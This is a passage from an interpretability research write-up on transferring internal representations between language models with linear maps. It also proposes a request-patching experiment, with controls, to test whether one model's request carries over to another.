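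Restricting the map to linear functions does not by itself prevent overfitting. If the experiment uses only three requests and A's vectors for them are linearly independent, some matrix sends them to any three vectors we choose. Such a map is a lookup table, and only testing it on a new request can reveal this. Even a single learned direction can overfit. When Kumon and Yanaka trained a direction to locate their grammatical mechanism, it failed on sentences with new vocabulary and templates, whereas ordinary patching gave consistent results.

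A map with lower error can be worse at matching sentences to their translations. Zhou and colleagues compared a rotation with a less restricted linear map and a small neural network. The rotation had the largest error, but it matched 89% of sentences correctly, compared with 81% for each of the other two. A rotation preserves all the angles between A's vectors, so it can't rearrange them to fit B.

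The directions for correct answers and positive reviews work like probes, so their success doesn't show that the target model uses the information. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found information about correctness that transferred between most pairs of models, but removing it changed only 1.5% of their predictions. The causal evidence in Armstrong and colleagues' study is for a different direction, which makes models refuse to answer. When the map's data included suitable examples, a version of this direction carried over from another model was as effective as the target's own, and random directions had almost no effect.

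### An experiment that would move a request

None of these experiments carries a request from one model to another. In ORION's terms, the country in Zhou and colleagues' prompts is the context and "capital" is the request, so the German model applied its own request to a context from the English model. For the two-step account, the opposite transfer is more important. It could use Pythia-2.8b as model A and a Llama 2 model as model B:

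1. In each model, find the layer where request-patching works best.
2. Fit a linear map between the last-token vectors at these two layers. Use many questions about stories, such as a character's age or hobby, but no questions about cities or jobs.
3. Run model A on the Valencia story with the request for the city, and on the same story with the request for the job. Repeat this with other stories and average the vectors for each request.
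4. Give model B the Cusco story with the request for Michael's job, and add the mapped difference between the two averages to its last-token vector:

$$z_B \leftarrow z_B + W\big(\bar{z}_A(\text{city}) - \bar{z}_A(\text{job})\big)$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one story, and the map should preserve the difference better than a full vector because the difference is a direction. If model B answers "Cusco", it has applied A's request to its own story. If it answers "Architect", either the intervention was too weak or the map failed to preserve the request. The stories should introduce their details in varying order, so that B would answer with some other word if it had received a position instead of the request.

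Model B's own difference vector would give the highest score we could expect. The experiment should also include a map from an untrained copy of model A, and one from a layer of A that the request hasn't reached yet. If either of these works as well as the real map, the request is coming from the map rather than from model A.

A clear success would support the claim that the same information passes between the steps in both models, at least for this pair and these questions. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the models might represent requests differently or the map's data might not cover those requests. Adding questions about cities and jobs to the map's data would help check the second possibility, but it would also make a lookup table possible again.

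Another useful test would be to map between two models where the mapping should fail. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the last token hardly ever carries a request, because the model has already turned it into a position by then. A direction that means "the star" in another model should therefore have no counterpart at that token. If a map still made Qwen3-VL find the star in a new image, we'd have good reason to distrust the successes of similar maps elsewhere.
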